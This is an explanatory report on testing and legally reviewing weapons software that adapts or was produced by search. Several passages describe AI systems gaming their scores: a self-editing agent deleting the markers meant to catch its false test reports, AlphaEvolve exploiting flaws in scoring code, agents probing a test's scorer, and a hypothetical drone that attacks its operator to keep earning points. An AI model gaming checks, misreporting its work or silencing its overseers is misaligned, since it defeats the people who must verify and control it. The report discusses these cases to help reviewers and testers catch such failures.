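Suppose shrapnel tears off part of a drone's left wing. The flight controller commands level flight, but the sensors measure a roll to the left. The controller moves the remaining control surfaces further, measures the roll again, and keeps adjusting until the aircraft is level. It measures the error many times a second, so it can soon detect a wrong adjustment from the aircraft's movement.

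Target recognition has no comparable feedback. If the weapon mistakes a baker's van for an army truck and destroys it, the camera may record much the same explosion as a truck would make, and the software may count the attack as a success. Someone would have to identify the vehicle and correct the software's record, which may take days or never happen. The effects also differ, because adapting flight control changes how the weapon reaches a place, while adapting target recognition changes what it attacks there.

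Flight control still belongs in the inventory. A damaged aircraft may need longer to break off a dive, so a supervisor would have to call off the attack earlier. The Military Aviation Authority's notice concerns flight path, propulsion and safety features. Even there, the Authority expects adaptive systems in safety-related roles to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers know better how to assure them. But banning all adaptation would mean losing more damaged aircraft, and it would do almost nothing for control over targeting. A general permission for "adaptive software" would be worse, because it could allow adaptive targeting to be approved on evidence about flight control.

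### How a small change can matter

Suppose a weapon's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The recogniser detects 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles. An update then raises that false-alarm rate to 3% and changes nothing else.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 980 | About 10 | About 29 |
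| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | 34% | 61% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 98.9% | 97.0% |

For a false-alarm rate *f*, the civilian share of flagged vehicles is 980*f* / (980*f* + 19). This share is high even at a 1% false-alarm rate because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1. The update raised it from a third to three in five, yet a supplier could truthfully report that accuracy had fallen by about two percentage points, which most readers would think tolerable. A drone crew would have to check and reject the extra civilian vehicles, whereas an autonomous weapon might attack them.

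Such a rise can happen without any retraining. Someone who wants the weapon to find the twentieth military vehicle may lower the level of certainty it needs to flag a target, which usually causes more false alarms too. This threshold is a single number, so it is easy to leave out of an inventory.

By the same calculation, an update that lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the civilian share of flagged vehicles to about one in five. Freezing the software also gives no protection if the traffic changes. If the enemy withdraws most of its vehicles, so that only 5 in 1,000 are military, the original recogniser will flag about two civilian vehicles for every military one, even though its error rates are unchanged.

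### Catastrophic forgetting

Training software on something new may make it lose some of what it learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the software stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers. Training on new examples adjusts those numbers to get the best score on those examples. If the old examples are no longer in the training data, the score doesn't measure how well the software still handles them.

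Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this in software that identifies radar signals, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They taught a network 54 types of radar signal in ten successive groups. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of signals of a given type that the software finds with the share of its identifications that are right. When they trained the network on each new group alone, its final score was 25.3%. A network trained on the old and new data together reached 73.0%. With the first method, the score on an earlier group fell by an average of 60.9 percentage points from when the network learned it to the end of the experiment.

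These figures come from the easier version of the test, in which the researchers gave the network each signal's group. A weapon that picks up an unknown signal would not normally have that information. Without it, the network trained on one group after another scored 0.9%, while the jointly trained network still scored 72.5%.

Most of the good remedies involve keeping some of the old data. The best existing method scored 68.7% in the easier version, where the network was given the group, and 43.3% in the harder one, where it was not. Rabie and colleagues combined techniques to raise these scores to 74.2% and 48.2%, which more or less solved the easier version but left the harder one far from solved. Conditions in the field may well be harsher, because the researchers labelled every new signal correctly and marked where each new group began. All their signals were also synthetic, so results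 on real ones could be better or worse.

Forgetting can be much milder when the software has to recognise the same things under new conditions. In *PRISM-AMC* (2026), a program that identifies how radio signals carry information was trained on five sets of conditions in turn. With ordinary training, its scores on the earlier sets fell by about 10 points on average, and a remedy reduced the loss to about 6. After ordinary training it scored 99.5% on the newest set and 78.9% on the oldest, so a tester who tried only the newest conditions would have thought the update nearly perfect. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a known problem in target recognition from radar images too.

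If the inventory says that the supplier retrains the recogniser, the reviewer should also ask whether the supplier still has the old data and trains on it again. If the supplier has kept all of it, a new version installed by people need not lose much of what the old one learned. A weapon that learns in flight may not have enough storage for the old data, or enough time to train on it again.

### Feedback loops

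A weapon on patrol rarely has anyone to label what its sensors record. Its software can still learn by treating its own classifications as correct and training on them. If most of them are right, the software may adjust to dust or poor light and become more accurate for a while. But it also trains on its mistakes, which makes it more likely to repeat them.

Many programs of this kind run two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, labels the incoming pictures, and the other, the student, adjusts itself to agree. After each step the teacher moves a little towards the student:

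new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

Developers usually set β at 0.999, so the teacher changes slowly. But after *n* steps, the original settings directly make up only β^*n* of the teacher, or about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of settings the student learned from the teacher's earlier labels.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested what this does over time in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. They gave badly corrupted photographs to a model that had learned to recognise everyday objects in clean ones.

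| | One pass through the photographs | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% correct | 18.0% correct |
| Self-adapting, with a teacher that changes | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Self-adapting, with a teacher that stays fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

Over a single pass, the changing teacher looked clearly better than the frozen model. Performance began to decline after the second pass, and the average over all twenty passes was less than half the frozen model's. Keeping the teacher fixed stopped the feedback, because the student's mistakes could no longer affect the labels.

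This was a stripped-down program, but Sójka and colleagues also tested four complete methods on five sets of pictures, with small and large batches. In 21 of these 40 long runs, the adapting model did worse than the frozen one by at least a percentage point. With a fixed teacher, this happened in three runs. However, one method reached 52.8% over twenty passes with a changing teacher and only 35.4% with a fixed one, because the fixed teacher kept the student from changing enough.

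Another experiment, in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), found no decline when three methods adapted through 256 batches of corrupted pictures without a reset. The accuracy of one method, TENT, rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on noisy pictures between their first and second appearance. But when Sójka and colleagues ran TENT on the same kind of pictures for twenty passes, its accuracy averaged 20.1% over the whole run, against 56.5% for the frozen model. The experiments may have differed in more than length, but the most likely explanation is that 256 batches were too few for the errors to build up. So a self-adapting weapon that performs well in a week-long trial could still get worse by the third month.

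None of these pictures came from a weapon, so the percentages are weak evidence of how fast a military recogniser would go wrong. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the pictures show, and an enemy could try to speed it up by supplying misleading ones. The errors may build up slowly, which researchers call drift, or quickly, which they call collapse. In a collapse, according to *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the software may end up using only a few labels. If "army truck" were one of them, the software could apply it to other vehicles on the road and put the people in them in danger.

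Periodically resetting the software to its approved version makes later changes reversible, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises the usual methods for resetting too often or too rarely, and for discarding everything the software has learned. An inventory entry marked "reversible by reset" should therefore also specify who or what triggers the reset, and how anyone would know it was due.

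### Signs of an incomplete inventory

The clearest warning sign is a supplier who cannot say which settings the software can overwrite in flight. The supplier may simply not know, since the weapon may contain components from several companies, each of which knows only its own. But if nobody has a complete list of these settings, a legal reviewer cannot approve limits on the changes that have not been identified.

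An inventory with a single line for "the AI" is also too coarse, because that line may cover a frozen recogniser, an adjustable threshold and a tactics program that learns. An inventory that lists only programs is incomplete because it leaves out data files, such as signature libraries and priority lists. It may also omit changes that the supplier regards as routine, such as compressing or converting a model so that it runs on different hardware. The resulting model may give different answers from the one that passed the test, and the DoD manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion.

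A reviewer should be suspicious if the column for who decides contains only the word "automatic", or if nobody has ever practised restoring an old version. Two weapons with the same version number should behave the same way when testers give them the same inputs. If they don't, something has changed that the version number does not record.

The test officer can check much of this without understanding the software. The officer only needs to copy the weapon's memory before and after a flight and compare the copies. Many differences will be harmless, such as those in a flight log or a stored position. Each difference should match a line in the inventory. If one does not, the supplier should have to explain it before the weapon flies again.

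## Examining how the behaviour was produced

If a search produced a weapon's software, much of the explanation for its behaviour lies outside the finished program, in the score used to select candidates and the simulator used to test them. An inventory of what can change in the weapon doesn't explain why the software behaves as it does.

Even if a weapon passes its tests, how its behaviour was produced still matters, because testers can try only a small part of what the weapon may meet. The score helps them choose which part. If the score omits a rule, the search did not select for behaviour that follows it, so they should check compliance with that rule first. The supplier will probably also use the same score to train the next version, so a flaw in it can come back with every update.

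### A patrol drone that leaves its area

Suppose the managers of a nature reserve want drones to look for forest fires. The drones must stay inside the reserve because an airfield is just beyond its eastern edge. Engineers use an evolutionary algorithm to find a good flight pattern, and score each candidate on the area its camera covers per minute. The whole team knows about the airfield, but the score does not account for it.

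In one round, the simulator flies five candidates for an hour each, and the program keeps the best two. The table gives the original score and two attempts to correct it.

| Candidate | Minutes outside the reserve | Original score: hectares seen per minute | First correction: count only land inside the reserve | Second correction: zero for any crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
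| B | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| C | 1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

On the original score, D ranks first and C second. Both cross the boundary because a wide, fast turn over the airfield wastes less time than a tight turn inside the reserve. After one round, every pattern that stayed inside is gone, and the next batch will be variations on C and D. This looks like progress to the engineers because the survivors average 7.55, compared with 6.62 for the whole batch.

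The first correction fails because D still wins. D spends 54 of its 60 minutes inside, so it scores 8.0 × 54/60 = 7.2. It now scores nothing for looking at the airfield, but it still benefits from turning there. Under the second correction, B and A survive. The best score falls from 8.0 to 6.6, and a manager who saw only those two numbers might think the corrected search had done worse.

The second correction also has a weakness. If all five candidates had crossed the boundary, all would have scored zero, and the program would have had no basis for choosing between them.

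### Evolved manoeuvres for the X-31

In the 1990s, researchers used a learning classifier system, which evolves a population of rules, to look for new manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could keep manoeuvring at angles where a conventional aircraft stalls. Shafi and Abbass explain such systems with noughts and crosses in *A Survey of Learning Classifier Systems in Games*. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as "if the centre is empty, whatever the other squares hold, play the centre". The system picks among the rules that match the board, then adjusts their fitness according to the result, for example 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. A genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, breeds new rules from the fitter ones.

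Small differences in the fitness calculation can greatly change which rules survive, even when the game and the reward stay the same. Some early systems ranked rules by the reward they had collected, and rules that were far too general multiplied. A later design helped to solve this problem by ranking rules by how accurately they predicted the reward.

The X-31 system fought simulated duels against one conventional fighter and found manoeuvres that exploited the X-31's unusual abilities. Test pilots liked the manoeuvres but objected that the opponent always followed the same strategy. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) therefore let both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but it became hard to say how good either was.

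Smith and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the red queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. If an aircraft wins half its fights in round 1 and half in round 100, both sides may have improved greatly, or neither may have improved at all. To find out, someone has to fly the newest version against saved older versions or an opponent from outside the experiment. A supplier who reports that a program wins 90% of its fights should therefore also identify the opponents.

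The X-31 researchers wanted to discover tactics, and did not intend the system to control an aircraft in flight. Other researchers wanted opponents that would surprise trainees. Harrison, Worden and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation*, proposed evolutionary methods because simulated enemies tend to do similar things at similar times. These projects are good evidence that a search can find tactics nobody specified, but their designers wanted surprise, so it would be unfair to cite the surprises as a failure of the method.

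### ALPHA and the colonel

ALPHA also began as a training opponent. The company Psibernetix developed it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory to control enemy aircraft in a simulator. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes it as a tree of small controllers that use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so an aircraft can be both somewhat "far away" and somewhat "close". The rules combine such statements, for example by firing if the launch computer's confidence level is moderate and earlier shots have been very accurate.

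People designed the tree, and a search program called EVE tuned it. EVE worked much like a genetic algorithm and ran each candidate in its own copy of the simulator. The score rewarded kills and penalised misses and losses, which the developers thought could by itself produce a competent controller. They also continually subtracted points for the danger to each of ALPHA's aircraft, because otherwise a narrow escape would score the same as a safe victory.

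Ernest and Cohen write that they designed the fitness function to "completely capture the meaning of good behavior". At most, it captures what it means to fight well. The mission they describe has four red fighters controlled by ALPHA, two blue fighters, a blue radar aircraft and no bystanders. A score from this mission therefore doesn't measure whether ALPHA could tell a fighter from an airliner, as the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to do.

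Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and former air-combat instructor, flew against ALPHA in the simulator. He had easily beaten the laboratory's older controller, but he scored no kills in repeated attempts against the mature ALPHA, which shot him down every time. ALPHA had shorter-range missiles and no radar aircraft, though it usually had more fighters.

This result shows that ALPHA was a very hard opponent for one expert in one simulator. It is weaker evidence for any broader claim, because Lee had helped develop ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper, which does not state the number of fights and describes its results as preliminary. Design Engineering reported that ALPHA had also beaten other experts, and that its aerodynamic and sensor models needed to be more realistic.

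Ernest and Cohen say that people can still read ALPHA's rules after the search. They also say they can translate the rules into formal logic and use a program to check a property for all possible starting conditions at once. If so, evolutionary search can produce software that people can explain. But the program can check only the properties that someone writes down. For example, the patrol drone would have passed if nobody had written down the reserve's boundary.

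### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems' program beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in five straight fights, according to DARPA (2020).

Heron trained its program, Falco, by reinforcement learning. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the training took about five weeks and billions of fights against a league of 102 other programs. Falco turned hard at its opponent and fired head-on. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Against other programs, it destroyed 213 simulated aircraft and lost 16.

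Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which excludes head-on attacks. These rules are mainly meant to prevent collisions in training, but a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the wreckage.

The contest's scoring helps to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose program for Lockheed Martin came second, give the formula. If the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet, the damage per second was

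(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

and otherwise it was zero. This comes to 0.4 at 2,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet. A program therefore did more damage the closer it came, right down to the distance at which the training rule would have told a pilot to stay away. Below 500 feet it did no more damage, but the simulation had no rule against going there.

Calling this gaming the score would be a stretch. The contest allowed the tactic, and the DARPA programme manager said that both aircraft routinely violated the training limits. Those limits would not apply in real combat, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous system take that shot at an enemy. Falco also stayed within a real F-16's physical limits, according to *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

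Still, Banger was in the habit of following the rules, and thought that the program exploited his reluctance to risk a collision. Software acquires such habits only if people put them into its score, its simulator or its fixed rules. Pilots may follow many rules that they would not think to mention to an engineer.

Engineers also found and corrected a fault during the trials. Any aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight, yet Heron's early programs went below that limit almost half the time when they were defending. Heron worked on this before the final. In the fifth fight Banger took the combat down low, but Falco stayed above the limit.

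Five fights against one pilot is a small sample, but Pope and colleagues report that their own program, which had a different design, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. Together, the two results make luck an unlikely explanation for the victory. They apply to software that was not allowed to learn during the events.

### Reading a score

The score for a combat program is often a weighted sum. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for training air-combat software, the reward to aircraft *i* is

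*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

where each *r*ᵢⱼ measures one thing, such as survival, safe altitude or missile hits, and *w*ⱼ is its weight. Setting a weight to zero switches the term off. A reviewer therefore needs the weights as well as the list of terms, because a supplier could truthfully list "safe altitude" as part of the score and give it no weight.

The weights determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Suppose the patrol drone's engineers subtract points for each minute outside the reserve, instead of giving a zero for any crossing. At 0.1 per minute, D scores 7.4 and still wins. At 0.3, D falls to 6.2, and C wins with 6.8 despite spending one minute over the airfield. B, which never leaves the reserve, comes first only when the penalty is above 0.5. Someone who read only that the score "penalises boundary violations" could not tell which of the three had won.

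A weighted score lets success elsewhere outweigh a penalty, which is more troubling when the penalty is for harm to civilians. The score determines how much civilian deaths count against other results, whether or not anyone has discussed it, and if it has no term for those deaths, they count for nothing. An absolute prohibition is probably better placed in a fixed program outside the learned software, where it can't be traded against other goals.

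Developers can sometimes remove a loophole in the scoring in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its simulated fighter the final reward only if a missile hits the opponent, so ramming does not earn it. A reviewer should still check what penalty ramming carries, because the score also subtracts a little at every step for distance from the opponent. In a score of this kind, a collision that ended the fight early would also end the subtractions, so the designers might need a separate penalty for losing the aircraft.

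These scores are hard to write. If a program earns points only for the final result, it may never succeed by chance and so never learn anything. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, which engineers call reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues, who organised the contest for DARPA at a Johns Hopkins laboratory, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that shaping often encourages behaviour its designers did not intend. It can also keep a program from finding the best solution, because people have already specified part of the answer.

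DeMay and colleagues instead began with easier tasks and made them harder as their program improved. The program trained against a store of frozen older versions of itself, and whenever it won often enough, they added a copy of it to the store. This avoids some of the problems of shaping, but a reviewer also has to see the sequence of tasks and the store of opponents.

Training may also use more than one score. The Lockheed program had three separately trained low-level components, each with its own reward function, and another component that chose between them. Heron's league contained programs with different rewards. A supplier who hands over one reward function may have left out others that shaped the result.

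*BVR Sim* can display each term separately, and a reviewer could ask for this breakdown for the winning candidate to see where the points came from. The breakdown would not show a boundary crossing if nobody had thought to record one, so the reviewer should also watch some replays.

### Score gaming in code and mathematics

More blatant cases come from outside the armed forces. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, a search was designing a controller for brakes that stop a landing aircraft, and the score penalised large forces. The search produced a controller that applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory for that number, and the simulator recorded it as zero. The controller got a perfect score, although the landing would have killed a real pilot.

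Another search was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the items in the output were in order, and the search produced a program that passed by returning an empty list, which has no items out of order.

These accounts are anecdotes, the word used in the collection's subtitle, but they are credible because they come from the people who ran the experiments, many of whom had published the work. They establish that such failures happen in very different kinds of search, but not how often, because researchers chose them for being surprising and nobody counted the searches that went as planned.

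In newer systems a language model proposes the variations, which were mostly random in older ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a model to suggest changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 steps, where the best known method had needed 49. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues on dozens of problems, reported that it was extremely good at finding flaws in the scoring code. When they asked for points at equal distances from one another and allowed a tiny rounding error, it put many of the points in almost the same place.

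The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, applies this kind of search to a program that edits its own code. It raised its success rate on a set of software repairs from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop it from falsely reporting that it had run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports. They discovered this because they had kept a record of every change.

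Digital Red Queen (2026), also involving Sakana AI, returns to the problem that Smith and colleagues met. A language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared computer memory, and each new program must beat the earlier winners. The researchers also tested the winners against human-written programs that had played no part in the search. Successive winners generally did better against these too, so their improvement was not limited to beating one another.

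METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

A random change to a program usually breaks it, whereas a language model can generate changes that resemble tricks people have used before. Searches that use language models therefore seem likely to find loopholes sooner than older searches that relied on random changes, though these cases alone do not prove it. A reviewer should ask what a search could change as well as what it was set up to improve.

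### From the simulator to the aircraft

The corrected patrol score gives a drone zero for crossing the boundary. If the simulator has no wind, the highest-scoring candidate may fly two metres inside the boundary along its whole length. On the first windy day it will drift over the airfield, even though the score contained the right rule. Engineers could add wind to the simulator and vary it from flight to flight, or require a wide margin from the boundary.

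Every simulator is wrong about something, and a search makes this worse because it selects for the errors that help. Suppose 200 candidates are all equally good, with a true score of 70, but the simulator misjudges each one independently, with a typical error of 5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 200 will on average appear to score

70 + 2.75 × 5 ≈ 84

where 2.75 is the expected maximum of 200 draws from a standard normal distribution. The apparent gain of 14 points consists entirely of error. Running the winner again in the same simulator will not reveal this if the error comes from how the simulator is built, because the winner will benefit from the same flaw each time. Running it in a simulator that another team has built independently might.

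A simulator can also be realistic in one respect and crude in another. Pope and colleagues describe the AlphaDogfight model of the F-16's flight as highly accurate, but the simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. Falco won partly through very precise aim, which probably depended on that information. The guns were also simplified, since a program did damage just by keeping its opponent in the cone. ALPHA's simulator included noise and possible sensor failures, but its aircraft were not models of any particular type.

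More realistic simulators usually run more slowly, and these methods need a great many simulated flights. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, FFI, tried using machine learning to produce air-combat behaviour in a simulator designed for military training. Learning took up to 44 hours of computing, equivalent to 92 days of simulated flight. FFI concluded that the simulator could not run fast and give reliable data at the same time, and that machine learning needed a simpler, faster one. Using a simpler simulator is reasonable for research, but someone then has to check how much the simplification affected the result.

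Running the search on real hardware is one way to try to avoid the gap between simulation and hardware. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, did this in 1996 with a reconfigurable chip. His fitness function rewarded circuits that could tell a low tone from a high one. After several thousand rounds, he had a circuit that did this perfectly, using only a small part of the chip and no clock. Some of its cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip, and it worked only within the temperature range in which it had evolved, which spanned about ten degrees Celsius.

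Thompson's circuit was evolved on a physical chip, without a simulator, and the search exploited the physical details of that particular chip. This is better evidence than most stories about evolved designs, because Thompson published the circuit and tested what it depended on. For a weapon, it suggests that good results from one prototype may not carry over to other copies or to cold weather. Real flights are still necessary, and the Air Force Research Laboratory has paired its digital test environment with flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16.

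### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about score gaming in a weapon describes an experiment that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for testing AI in the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, which left it with fewer points, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

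News organisations around the world repeated this as a test result. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

As a thought experiment, suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. A drone that complies scores 70. If the drone attacks whenever it has not received a "no", silencing the operator gains it 30 points. If it needs a "yes" before each attack, silencing the operator reduces its score to zero. The story therefore depends heavily on whether the drone attacks by default or needs approval, a detail most retellings leave out.

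It also requires a simulator in which the drone can attack its own operator and a score that does not penalise doing so. Engineers could make both mistakes, and the cases from code suggest that a search might then find the loophole. But the story is not evidence that this has happened or is likely to. A reviewer who hears it cited as an experiment should disregard it, but should still ask what a weapon does when it gets no answer from its operator.

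### How far the results carry over to weapons

Score gaming requires only a search and a score that differs from what people want. There is no reason why weapons software should be immune, and DeMay and colleagues found the risk serious enough to warn about it in a dogfighting contest. However, some of the most striking cases depended on access that a weapon's software might not have. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit the code that its score depended on, whereas a recogniser that learns from labelled pictures cannot change the labels.

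This protection weakens if the weapon learns in use from its own classifications, because those classifications then partly determine its score. The results from self-editing code are therefore more relevant to such a weapon than to one with frozen software.

Errors in code and mathematics are also easier to catch than errors made by weapons. Tao could see that points piled on top of one another were not a real solution, and the fault in the repaired sorting program was obvious from its output. A weapon's attack on the wrong vehicle may go unnoticed. However, armed forces have good reasons to test weapons more carefully than researchers test a sorting program. Heron's work on low flying also shows that developers can correct a known fault.

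The results of the military experiments apply best to flying and tactics. They do not apply well to the choice of targets, because every opponent in the X-31, ALPHA and AlphaDogfight simulations was a legitimate target and the software was never required to spare anyone. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of whether learned software would attack civilians.

A reviewer can ask the supplier for a list of each time the software surprised its developers during training and what they changed in response. Developers who watched their search closely will almost certainly have such a list. If the supplier says that nothing surprising happened in thousands of rounds, the reviewer should ask who was monitoring the training and whether they would have noticed a surprise.

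## Testing software that may change again

A test officer can begin with the surprises that developers noticed during training, but approval also requires evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. Commanders depend on that evidence when no person will approve each strike. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls such trust in a system's performance indirect control, as distinct from direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine. The paper notes that US policy on autonomous weapons has required rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests since 2012.

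An update weakens indirect control because testers measured the old version. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed and on how much testing people can repeat before the next change.

### A test plan

Suppose a force wants approval for a loitering weapon that attacks enemy radars. A plan for testing it might have six steps:

1. Operating limits: the force writes down what it wants approved. Here, the weapon may attack two types of radar, once per flight, inside a marked area, for up to two hours and in winds of up to 15 metres per second.
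2. Conditions: testers choose what to vary within those limits, such as the weather, the amount of jamming and the number of civilian transmitters nearby.
3. Simulation: they run the software through many thousands of simulated flights, mainly to look for failures.
4. Live trials: they fly the real weapon without a warhead. Some flights repeat simulated ones, so that testers can compare the two.
5. Tests at and beyond the limits: they put one radar just inside the boundary and another just outside it, let the two hours run out in the middle of a search, and fly in stronger winds than the force asked for.
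6. Voiding conditions: they record which changes would make the results invalid.

The fifth step matters because commanders will sometimes misjudge the wind. In a wind of 17 metres per second, a weapon that misses more radars is much less worrying than one that starts to attack the wrong transmitters.

Testing every combination in the second step quickly becomes unmanageable. With four kinds of weather and three settings for each of five other factors, there are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 combinations. Statisticians can choose 18 of these so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) recommends this approach, called design of experiments, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The 18 combinations could still miss a failure that needs snow, dusk and jamming together. Because they were chosen for variety, estimating how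 often the weapon will fail in use takes a separate set of trials that resemble use.

For the sixth step, the record can start with the inventory of what can change and give the version of every item. It should also identify the training data, because, according to NRAC, a US Navy research advisory committee, learning software "is transformed by the data used to train it". It should list assumptions about the enemy too, such as which radars it owns. Without this record, a force may field a weapon that differs from the one it tested. DOT&E found that some tests in 2025 were inadequate partly because the tested systems did not represent the fielded ones.

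### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks wrongly in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent trials that resemble those uses. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Even a bad weapon may get through a short test by luck. Testers therefore ask how high *p* could be while still giving a clean run 5% of the time. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they find it by solving

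(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 240 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1¼ days |
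| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12½ days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 125 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | Nearly 3½ years |

If the supplier issues an update every week, testers can complete only 1,680 trials of each version. If no trial fails, they can conclude that the failure rate is below about one in 560, but only on the day the version is replaced. With twice as many trials a day, testers could finish in a little over six days, leaving less than a day of approved use before the next update. Forces at war may want updates at least this often.

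Even a good weapon, one that fails only once in 10,000 uses, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. After one failure, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. Running that many takes nearly twenty days.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose testers fly ten trials a day at each of 24 sites, and the weapon does the same thing every time at a given site. Each day's ten trials at a site then count as only one, so the testers effectively run 24 trials a day instead of 240, and the testing takes 125 days instead of twelve and a half.

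A low average failure rate can also hide a dangerously high rate in one condition. If 1% of the trials take place in snow, 2,995 trials include about 30 snowy ones. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, so the weapon might still fail in nearly one snowy attack out of ten. A commander in a cold country should ask for the snow result separately.

Software that learns in use is harder still to test, because the trials can't all count towards one fixed version. Testers could treat a whole period of use as one trial. They would let many copies learn through different simulated 90-day wars, and count how many went wrong at any point. To show that fewer than one in 100 copies would go wrong, they would need 299 trials without a failure, or nearly 74 years of simulated use. A large computer might manage that, but only if the simulator can produce 90 days of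 realistic war.

### What simulated trials can add

Simulated flights are cheap, so it is tempting to run a million and skip most of the live ones. But whenever the real weapon fails, either the simulated weapon also fails in the same situation or the simulator has missed the failure. It follows that

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator misses real failures

A million simulated flights without a failure reduce the first term to about three in a million. To measure the second term, testers must fly real missions and compare them with simulated ones, and the 3/*n* rule applies to these comparisons too. After 299 matched flights in which the simulator missed nothing, the second term could still be as high as 1%. The whole bound is then also about 1%, and another million simulated flights would hardly lower it.

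Engineers may have good reasons to trust a simulator further than this. For example, they understand how air flows over a wing and have checked it many times. But they know much less about how mud on a truck affects a recogniser. An update can also make the software depend on a part of the simulator that nobody has checked.

Simulation is better for finding failures than for ruling them out, since testers can check a simulated failure with a live flight. It is also unavoidable, since live testing in every combat scenario is, according to DOT&E, "simply not feasible". But DOT&E reports that rival states are developing weapons faster than its engineers can validate detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two validated threat models to test against. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, both because there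 was too little money or staff to check the simulations.

### Why an enemy spoils the statistics

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials resemble use. This is often roughly true in ordinary engineering, but it is less likely in war because an enemy looks for a weapon's weak points.

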